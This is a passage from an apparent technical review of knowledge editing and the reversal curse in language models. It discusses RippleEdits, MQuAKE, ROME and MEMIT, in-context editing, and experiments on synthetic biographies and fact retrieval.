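| Compositionality II | The edited fact as the second hop | The founder of Paisley Park Records now has Carminowe as a sibling |
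| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The edits in RippleEdits come in three groups. The "recent" group contains real facts added to Wikidata after July 2022. The "random" group contains false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and the "popular" group contains false facts about subjects with much-viewed Wikipedia pages. The abstract gives the size of the benchmark as 5K edits, but the data table lists 4,000 (2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 popular).

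Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues removed every edit after which the model did not produce the new object when asked for it directly. They also removed every query that the model had answered wrongly before the edit. A low score therefore can't be explained by a failed insertion or by missing knowledge. However, this filtering leaves each model with a different set of queries. For GPT-J, 34% of the queries about random subjects and 76% of those about popular ones remained, so comparisons between models, or between groups of subjects, are not quite like for like.

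### What RippleEdits found

ROME, MEMIT and MEND, applied to models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), averaged between 38 and 66 over the six criteria. These averages include preservation and relation specificity, which a model can pass even if the edit changes nothing.

Aliasing was the easy case, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. "Prince Roger Nelson" ends in a different token from "Prince", so the high scores are evidence that the early layers often give two names for one entity similar keys, which ROME's formula requires for an edit to carry over from one name to the other. The filter may also have raised the scores, because it leaves only aliases that the model could already use.

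ROME's logical generalization score on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a well-known entity has more to change. In their data, a popular subject has 115 Wikidata facts on average, compared with 13 for a random one. Query selection may also contribute. The test kept only queries that GPT-J could answer, and it could answer so few about obscure subjects that these were probably the easier ones.

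Averaged over the three groups, ROME on GPT-2 scored about the same on both kinds of two-hop query, with 37.9% when the edited fact was the first hop and 37.7% when it was the second. Shi's later tests, described in the previous section, showed a wide gap between the two. The scoring may explain part of the difference between these results. Cohen and colleagues let the model generate up to 20 tokens and accepted the answer if the right name appeared anywhere among them, so a model could mention the bridge entity first or name several candidates.

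They also sorted 200 failures for each of three models, with the fact either inserted by ROME or stated in the prompt. Across these settings, 10% to 32% of the failures were the old answer. The rest were new wrong answers or refusals to commit, such as "unknown" or "a mystery". For ROME on LLaMA, 20.5% were the old answer, 45% were refusals and 34.5% were new wrong answers.

Edits evidently change the model's answers about related facts without making them correct, whereas in the simplest account of a failed edit the model keeps answering from the old facts. But this probably happens to true consequences less often than the percentages suggest. If the sample came from all six criteria, as the description suggests, it included preservation and specificity queries. The old answer is correct for those, so any failure on them falls into the other two categories.

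### The same fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared the editors with in-context editing, a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged. It puts the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asks the question. Averaged over the three groups, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3, the largest model they tried this way at 175 billion weights, had the best overall average, but on logical generalization it declined to answer in 49% of the responses they examined, compared with 28% for LLaMA.

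The account of factual recall in the first section suggests why. If the prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "Rome" is an input token, and the model can recall Italy and the Tiber from it as it would in any other text. The prompt also names the Eiffel Tower, so the model can connect a question that only describes the tower to that name. Editing the weights adds no such tokens to the input. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their scores.

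MeLLo, a more elaborate prompting method from Zhong and colleagues, stores the edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into sub-questions and drafts an answer to each. A search program fetches the stored sentence closest to the sub-question, and the model revises its draft if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with chain of thought. On MQuAKE-T the figures were 85.9% and 4.8%. Each step is a question about one fact, and the text contains the bridge entity, so the network never has to pass an edited fact from one layer to another.

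MeLLo's advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. With GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 52.1% with one case in the store to 30.9% with 3,000, while the share of cases where the search found every relevant edit fell from 88.1% to 59.7%. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from conflicts between cases, though the repaired subset was meant to remove them. The model also learns nothing in this setup, so without the edited sentence in its prompt, it again places the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

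### Which consequences move with an edit

Even a poor editor gets some consequences right, and Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a quantity that would indicate which. They started from the idea that two facts stored in the same weights should respond alike when those weights change. To measure the overlap they used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. For a fact with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact with $q_y$ and $a_y$, they define

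$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

This might work because a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ alters the probability of the related answer by about $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y) \cdot \Delta\theta$. If the change follows the gradient of the first fact, its effect on the second is proportional to the cosine between the two facts' gradients. When that cosine is near zero, training on the first fact barely changes the probability of the second, however strong the logical connection between them.

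The formula matches real edits less closely. ROME and MEMIT do not take small steps along a gradient. The formula also uses the facts the model holds before the edit, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is American and speaks English, whereas the edit has to raise the probability of Syria and then of Arabic. Qin and colleagues tested the formula on RippleEdits, mainly the popular group, using both editors on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2. Similarity correlated with the gain on queries whose answers should change, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for preservation and specificity queries, whose answers should stay the same.

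Their three failure cases are more instructive than the correlation:

- After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, both models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities of the statement and its negation rose almost in step.
- Asked which language he speaks, an edited model tended to answer "Syria". The question about language had a much higher gradient similarity with the word "Syria" than with the correct "Arabic".
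- After an edit in one language, Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, did poorly when asked in the other, and the similarity between the two versions was close to zero.

The abstract attributes all three to low similarity, which is misleading for negation, where the measured similarity was very high. In all three cases, an edit spreads to whatever shares weights with the edited sentence, which includes the sentence's negation but not its translation. The formula doesn't account for logical consequence, and when an edit does reach the right related facts, it may be because ordinary training happened to store them close together.

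Qin and colleagues state that they have shown correlation, not causation. Their plots contain two clusters, which they interpret as successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may reflect whether an edit worked at all rather than how far its effects spread.

### Do these edits have definite consequences?

Both benchmarks grade a model against one expected answer, but a counterfactual often doesn't have one, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues object (see the first section). For example, Cohen and colleagues write in their definitions for RippleEdits that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum and also the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum's country would change as long as the building stayed where it is, but the language need not change, since a city can change countries and keep its language for centuries. MQuAKE's *WALL-E* case likewise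 assumes that an eighteenth-century engineer could create a modern film and still have the same employer.

Hase and colleagues also consider edits whose consequences nobody can list. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. They also question whether training a model only to predict the next word should be expected to revise its beliefs at all. A model's original training text is fixed, so the model never had to learn what else to change when one fact changes, and a few more training steps are unlikely to draw on an ability the model never acquired.

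Ambiguity about which possible world an edit implies does not explain all of the measured failure. Some consequences hold in whichever world one picks, because siblinghood is symmetric and an alias refers to the same person. The changes in MQuAKE-T really happened, so the new Prime Minister's spouse is a recorded fact, yet ROME and MEMIT scored 0.3% there. LLaMA also gave the expected answers far more often when the fact was in its prompt than when ROME had written it into the weights. Doubtful answers in the key would hurt both methods, so they cannot account for this gap. However, the words "Imagine that" in the prompt give the model some of the context that Hase and colleagues say edits lack.

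Hase and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their own experiment, which uses the artificial world described in the first section. Some properties in that world depend on others. For example, a person's place of education changes the odds of each occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens, then inserted each fact with a rank-one LoRA update to the model's MLP layers.

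The edited model produced the inserted fact every time, but it did not come to accept a sentence stating that the fact "is true". When the Bayesian model changed its answer to a dependent question, the language model agreed with it 97% of the time before the edit and 1% after. For example, after an edit to where Grace Stone Coates was educated, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make that change. Its accuracy on other subjects barely changed.

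Vague questions are unlikely to explain a result of 1%. But the model was small and had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits, and Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better. They also tested only one editing method and inserted each fact through a single sentence.

### Two kinds of question under one score

A multi-hop score can also be misleadingly high when the edited fact is the last in the chain, because the right answer is then the object that the edit has just made more likely. A model that outputs "Syria" whenever DiCaprio comes up will be right about the country of the actor who played the lead in *Titanic*. It will be wrong about his language, because the edited fact comes earlier in that chain and the answer is a different word.

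MQuAKE mixes the two. In the repaired subset, 1,188 of the 3,000 cases have edits to every fact in the chain, so at least 39.6% of the questions end in an inserted object. If the edits in the other cases are spread evenly over the chain, the share is about 71%.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, scored first-hop and second-hop edits separately, which shows how much the mix of the two matters. They edited GPT-J with ROME and asked it two-hop questions from MQuAKE, using a prompt that encouraged direct answers. The edit changed the first hop in 240 cases and the second in 359. They compared ordinary ROME, which edits one layer, with a variant that writes the same fact into six layers.

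The average of the two positions rose from 16.1% with an edit at layer 5 to 31.6% with edits at six layers, and the paper presents this as a near doubling of multi-hop accuracy. The whole gain came from second-hop edits, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. For first-hop edits it fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. Applying these four figures to test sets with different mixtures gives the following scores:

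| Questions that end in the inserted object | Edit at layer 5 | Edits at six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| 20% | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| 50% | 16.1 | 31.6 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 36.5 |

The six-layer method performs worse than the ordinary one at the top of the table and four times as well at the bottom, although neither model has changed.

Side effects suggest that much of the gain comes from the model producing the new object regardless of the question. On CounterFact prompts about neighboring subjects, the old object remained more probable than the new one 76.3% of the time after the single edit and 17.0% after the six edits. In the second-hop cases, accuracy on the unedited first hop also fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. He and colleagues list this overfitting among ROME's failures, and they found that the edited signal suppresses other information in the hidden states. Some of the second-hop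 gain may still be real, because a copy of the fact in a later layer is available after the network has identified the bridge entity. The combined score cannot separate this real gain from the overfitting.

*PokeMQA* (2023) proposes a stricter measure, hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if the model's intermediate answers are also right. This excludes final answers that are right by luck, but the model has to write out its steps, so the measure cannot score latent reasoning. To assess latent reasoning, researchers have to report results for first-hop and second-hop edits separately.

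## Learning that A is B without learning that B is A

Most of the multi-hop failures in the previous section involve a second fact that the model already knew. A simpler kind of consequence follows from the inserted fact alone. If Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned on such a sentence in one order could not answer questions in the other order, a failure they called the reversal curse.

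Testing a reversed fact also avoids much of the ambiguity of counterfactual edits, as long as the reversal is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping A and B may not produce a statement that follows from the original. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" implies that Rome contains the Eiffel Tower, but "What is in Rome?" has thousands of correct answers. A clean test needs descriptions that fit exactly one person or thing.

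### Invented people and their descriptions

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, then paired them at random so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They made three groups of 30 people. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. They included the third group, which had both orders in separate documents, only to help the model learn that facts usually appear in both orders. With 30 paraphrases of each sentence, the training set had 3,600 short documents.

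They then asked the fine-tuned models about the people in new wordings. For GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, the share of exactly correct answers was as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly an effect of the scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero with other training settings, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and with a larger set of 40,000 documents.

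Checking only for exact answers might miss a weak association, so Berglund and colleagues also gave the model a description and compared the probabilities of the right name and a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs for each. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

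When the prompt stated the fact in one order, GPT-3 gave it in the other order 100% of the time in nearly every test, even at its smallest size. It therefore understands that "is" works both ways, but has difficulty using a fact in reverse when the fact is stored in its weights.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in facts from original training by asking GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning result, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders appeared in GPT-4's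 training text. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

A left-to-right language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

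The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" contributes several kinds of term to this sum:

- The name comes first, with no relevant text before it. Its terms make "Daphne Barrington" a little more likely in general, whatever the context.
- Once the name has appeared, the model has to predict "director" and the title. These terms change what the network retrieves at the tokens of the name.
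- Within the title, the model has to predict "Through" after "A Journey". These terms make the title easier to complete.

The training loss has no term for predicting "Daphne" after "A Journey Through Time". Under Geva and colleagues' account of recall, training therefore pushes the early layers to add information about the film at "Barrington", but not to add information about Barrington at "Time".

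A very simple model makes the asymmetry exact. Suppose the model is a table in which $W_{xy}$ is the score for $y$ coming after $x$, and the scores in each row determine the probabilities. Training on "A, then B" has these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{Ay}} = P(y \mid A) - \mathbf{1}[y = B], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{By}} = 0$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y=B]$ is 1 when $y$ is B and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts row A until B is almost certain to follow A, but leaves row B unchanged. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for a bilinear model and a one-layer transformer under certain assumptions, and reports the same asymmetry in experiments with deeper transformers.

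In a real network, all inputs share the same weights instead of having separate rows, so training on A also changes the response to B somewhat, but the probability test shows that this change does not favor the right name. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. They also point out that, because people often state a fact in both orders, a model could in principle have learned to raise the probability of "B is A" whenever it trained on "A is B". The group of people described in both orders was meant to encourage this, but it made no difference.

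Direct editing has the same limitation, as Meng and colleagues noted for ROME. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark that tests editors in both directions, and found that most did badly in the reverse direction.

### More people, larger models and reversed text

Fine-tuning on 3,600 documents is a small addition to an existing model, so the curse might disappear with enough data or with training from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and then gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on "inverse search" questions, which give some attributes and ask for the name. The fine-tuning questions were about half of the people, and the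 test questions were about the other half. The models had therefore seen many examples of the task and had read about everyone in the test.

Accuracy was near zero, even when the question gave every attribute and asked only for a first name. Guessing at random among the 400 possible first names would be right 0.25% of the time. Accuracy stayed near zero whether the questions came after the biographies in training or were mixed in with them. Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result with GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs when they scaled up to 5 million people and to models 5.5 times larger.

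Varying the text didn't help either, as long as the name came first. In one version, each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name repeated in every sentence. The name then followed some of the attributes, but the model could copy it from the opening sentence, which is probably why it learned no link from attribute to name. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name's first appearance after some of the attributes, so that the model had to produce the name from those attributes alone.

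Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It did much better at finding the preceding verse in the Bible, because it could write out the verse number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. The training text supports each of these steps in the direction required.

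They concluded that models trained from left to right cannot do inverse search unless the training data already contains the reversed order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law. A few things account for most mentions, so a rarely mentioned fact may never appear in its reversed order.

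### One entity, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, dispute the idea that transformers can't learn reversal. They trained GPT-2-style models on facts that can be stated in two directions, such as (Tom Smith, wife, Mary Stone) and (Mary Stone, husband, Tom Smith). The training data contained both directions for one set of entities, so that the model could learn the rule, and only one direction for another set. The test asked for the missing direction.

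Wang and Sun first represented each entity as a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. Models with 1 to 18 layers had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and trained the models to predict tokens in the ordinary way, accuracy was 0.0% for every model design. The rule and the facts were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the names.

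Wang and Sun relate this to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a system combines scattered information into one concept. They propose two causes, the first of which is inconsistency. When "Mary Stone" is the subject, the lower layers build a representation of her from the tokens of her name. When she is the object, the upper layers build a representation to predict those tokens, and nothing makes the two representations agree. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" teaches the model to produce her as an output, but answering the reversed question requires information attached to her as an input.

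The table model leaves out shared representations. It stores B as something to predict separately from B as something to start from, so training on one can't affect the other. A model that used one representation for both could learn something about B whenever it predicted B.

The other proposed cause is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs others with similar names. Suppose that two entities $a$ and $b$ occur in the same training step, and that their names produce activation patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the MLP layer that forms their representations. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the corrections that would reduce the loss fastest for each representation (the negative gradients). With learning rate $\eta$, and ignoring some details of the layer, the representation of $a$ changes by

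$$\eta\,\big(\|\alpha\|^2\, g_a + (\alpha\cdot\beta)\, g_b\big)$$

The first part corrects $a$ for its own errors. The second part adds the correction meant for $b$, in proportion to the overlap between the patterns. If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap is 0.5, half of the correction for $b$ also lands on $a$. The patterns for two people may overlap this way even if the people share only a surname.

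To test the inconsistency idea, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the vector that the lower layers form for the object's name, instead of the name's tokens, so that the same layers represent an entity in either role. These models learned reversal, but their accuracy fell as depth increased and as more entities shared names. In deeper models, it fell to near zero when 20 entities shared each first or last name. Replacing part of the lower layers with a very wide, sparse memory layer, which keeps the representations of different names separate, restored much of the lost accuracy. The memory layer did not help models that predicted tokens.

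This is good evidence that the two obstacles matter in small models with invented names, but weaker evidence that they explain the curse in large pretrained models, which Wang and Sun did not test for these causes. They also acknowledge that their fix requires knowing in advance where the model forms its concepts, and that their memory layer would hinder learning when one entity has several names. The inconsistency idea still applies beyond reversal. A two-hop question also requires the model to use as input an entity it has learned to produce as output.

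### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only one document in eight in the prompt. They scored the possible answers by their probability under the model and did not list them in the question.

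A multiple-choice test on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities gave the model four names to choose from, so chance was 25%. The model scored near chance before training, and nearly 100% on the reversed questions when its prompt contained the whole training set. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero because it always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, regardless of the description.

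Results on the other tests were less one-sided:

- **Nonsense comparisons.** The training set had 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with 10 different openings. The prompt still beat fine-tuning on the reversals, by a smaller margin. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the model much worse at using its prompt, so unfamiliar words may be part of the reason.
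- **Syllogisms.** There were 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", with six possible conclusions for each. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and the prompt did much better than fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can get some of these right by association alone, which fails for most forms of syllogism.
- **A connected body of knowledge.** They built 2,200 documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for the real terms. Here fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, though still worse than the prompt.

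The last result qualifies the reversal curse, because other facts in a connected body of knowledge can support the reversed one. For example, a model that has trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has another way to infer that eagles are birds. Berglund and colleagues' celebrities are isolated, so a model has no such related facts to use.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's skill with prompts to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence and, with the entire training set in the prompt, to infer what followed from each document. They then added the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as putting the original training data in the prompt on the celebrity test, and better in many of the other tests. The added text supplies the missing direction, as Allen-Zhu and Li's reordered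 biographies did, so the gain does not mean that the model learned to reverse facts by itself. A later section covers other ways to train on inferences.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only one family of models. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, putting the documents in the prompt did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, so the advantage of the prompt depends on how well the model can use it.

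### Newer models and other training objectives

Recent models still show a gap, though a much smaller one than GPT-4's on celebrity parents. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from their original training. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash had no gap. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and were easier for nine. Letting the models reason before answering narrowed the gap. The paper concludes that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

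There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. First, many of these facts probably appeared in both orders in training, while an inserted fact usually appears in only one. Second, a multiple-choice question contains the right name, so a model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, with Tom Cruise among the choices, can recall who Tom Cruise's mother is and pick him. This requires only the forward association, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model learned the reverse one.

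Reasoning probably helps in a similar way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to write out its reasoning and tested it on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. In one successful example, the model proposed names and checked what it knew about each. Overall, the model did better than one with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than one with the facts in its prompt.

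Other results suggest that an ordinary left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts to some extent. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized 100 facts about people's mothers. Training it on the reversed form of 50 of them improved its answers to reversed questions about the other 50. The improvement was larger when it had memorized the facts more thoroughly. This conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's near-zero result, but the experiment used a single relation and very few people, and the paper presents it as preliminary. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to break the curse just by adding a form of regularization to the training data.

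Changing what the model has to predict has a larger effect. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Diffusion language models go further and learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) compared one of them, LLaDA, with ordinary models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems:

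| Model | Next line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA has by far the smallest gap, but mostly because it scores lower on the next line. Its lead on the preceding line is only 4 to 8 points.

A model that gets better at reversal may still store "A is B" and "B is A" separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) used four reversal benchmarks to compare methods that train models to restore hidden tokens. Models succeeded only when training explicitly made them predict the source entity, the A in "A is B". Probes and distances between hidden states suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

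*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that a diffusion model may be able to represent the reverse association even when an edit fitted to the forward question has no effect on the reverse one. The editor it proposes therefore computes keys from both sides of the statement and installs both.

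## Synthetic biographies: text memorised but not tied to the name

The models in the reversal experiments could state a new fact in the direction they were trained on, but even that ability depends on how the training text presents the fact. In another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, like those in their inverse search tests. The models memorized the biographies almost perfectly but failed on simple questions, such as where a person was born, unless the training text contained several versions of each biography.

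### The biographies and the questions

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where the employer has its headquarters. The employer determines the headquarters city, and a program picked the other five attributes at random. The program then wrote one sentence per attribute, using about 50 templates for each. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, the sentences always follow the order above, and the full name appears only in the first sentence.

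Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights on this text until it predicted the first token of the attributes with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. The model had already been trained on the biographies of everyone in the test and on questions of the same form, so it only had to retrieve each person's facts from their name.

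The model gave the exact answer 9.7% of the time. Most of its successes were birth dates, which always came first after the name, but it got those right for only 33% of people. After all its weights were fine-tuned, the model answered nearly every question about the first half of the people, so it could handle the format. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because LoRA, which changes the model much less, helped only slightly. A model with 682 million weights, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

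Varying the biographies made a large difference, although the variations added no new facts:

| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

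Shuffling a single biography lowered accuracy, probably because the birth date no longer follows the name in every biography. In other versions of the experiment, repeating the full name in every sentence helped, and adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. The pattern was similar with more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

### Where the model can read a person's employer

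The training loss explains how a model can memorize a biography without linking its contents to the name. In the fixed order, the employer comes fifth, so training raises only

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

whereas the question requires $P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$. The birth date and birth city alone are nearly enough to identify a person. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, which makes 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with someone else. The model can therefore learn that whoever was born on a certain day in Princeton works at Meta, and never use the name.

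Allen-Zhu and Li used two probes to test for this. The first reads the model's last hidden layer at six points in a biography, each just before one of the attributes. They trained it on half of the people and tested it on the other half. For models trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to 100%. For models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it identified all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy from the first point, after only the name and a few more words.

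The second probe reads a hidden state after the model is given only the person's name. Its accuracy closely matched the accuracy on questions across the different versions of the training data. This supports the idea that the model can answer questions when it can get the attribute from the name alone, although the two accuracies could have risen together for some other reason, since rewriting the biographies changes the whole model. Allen-Zhu and Li also let the first probe adjust some of the model's attention weights, and its accuracy did not rise significantly, so a slightly better probe would probably not have found the missing facts.

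In a further version of the data, the university always came just before the major and the employer just before its city, but the order of these pairs was shuffled. The model then predicted the second attribute of each pair much better once it had read the first, even with several biographies per person. Rewriting therefore has to break up the particular regularity the model would otherwise rely on.

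Training a model to fill in hidden words instead of predicting text left to right narrows the reversal gap, but it did not solve this problem. A GPT-2 variant trained this way, which could see the text on both sides of a hidden word, answered well only on birth dates and majors. Most majors are single words, and the parts of a date are independent of one another. But for a birth city such as Bellevue, WA, the model could fill in one part from the other without using the name.

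### Why well-covered people help the others

Rewriting every document about every person may be impractical, so Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. Each celebrity had five shuffled biographies in different wordings, while each person in the original group still had only one shuffled biography. They fine-tuned the model on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about that group had not changed. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

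The probes showed that the model now stored the original group's attributes much closer to their names. A likely reason is that all names pass through the same weights. Only the name comes before a celebrity's employer in every version of the biography, so the model predicts the employer best by using the name. Once the early layers retrieve attributes from names in general, the same computation can store the attributes of someone with a single biography.

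The main experiment also provides weak evidence of this. With five shuffled biographies, a given attribute has about a 60% chance of coming first in at least one. In the other 40% of cases, the model never had to predict the attribute from the name alone, yet the probe found nearly all attributes at the name.

The experiment includes as many celebrities as people in the original group, and each celebrity has five biographies. The benefit also depends on how similar the two groups' biographies are. Training on Wikipedia articles and books instead of the celebrities' biographies did not help, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' formats differed, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were shuffled.

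### The same failure in pretrained models

Pretraining on varied texts about many real people may not be enough for a model to link new facts to new names. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (March 2026, not peer reviewed), Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion weights on one biography each of 10,000 invented people, then on questions about half of them. It scored 35.9% on questions about the other half. Pythia, another pretrained model, scored 10.5%.

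Llama's accuracy fell through the biography, from 78.9% for the birth date, which came first, to 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify a person's job from hidden states in the question format. It did much worse on hidden states from the full biography, but nearly as well on those from the job sentence alone. This suggests that the long text before the attribute caused the mismatch, and that the question format had little effect.

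Mixing the questions into the biography training, instead of adding them afterward, raised Llama's score to 74.7%. Allen-Zhu and Li's small model scored 86.6% with mixed training and one biography per person. That model first learned the facts of the people whose questions it saw, then memorized their biographies, and only later answered questions about everyone else. The questions seem to have the same effect as the celebrities' biographies, since they make the model predict an attribute from a name. However, questions made up 80% of the training text in that experiment, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

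How strongly the subject alone points to the answer also matters in Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They analyzed a one-layer transformer that learns facts as sequences of subject, relation and answer, and then meets questions in which a new token replaces the relation. They define the salience of a fact as

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^T\, W_V\, \phi(s)$$

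where $\phi$ gives the fixed vector for a token and $W_V$ is the matrix that attention uses to turn a token into a contribution to the output. Salience is thus the score that the subject gives to the answer by itself. They showed that the model can answer wrongly once its attention to the subject falls below a constant divided by $S$, even though $W_V$ still holds the fact. Such a fact is present but hard to reach, a possibility that a later section takes up.

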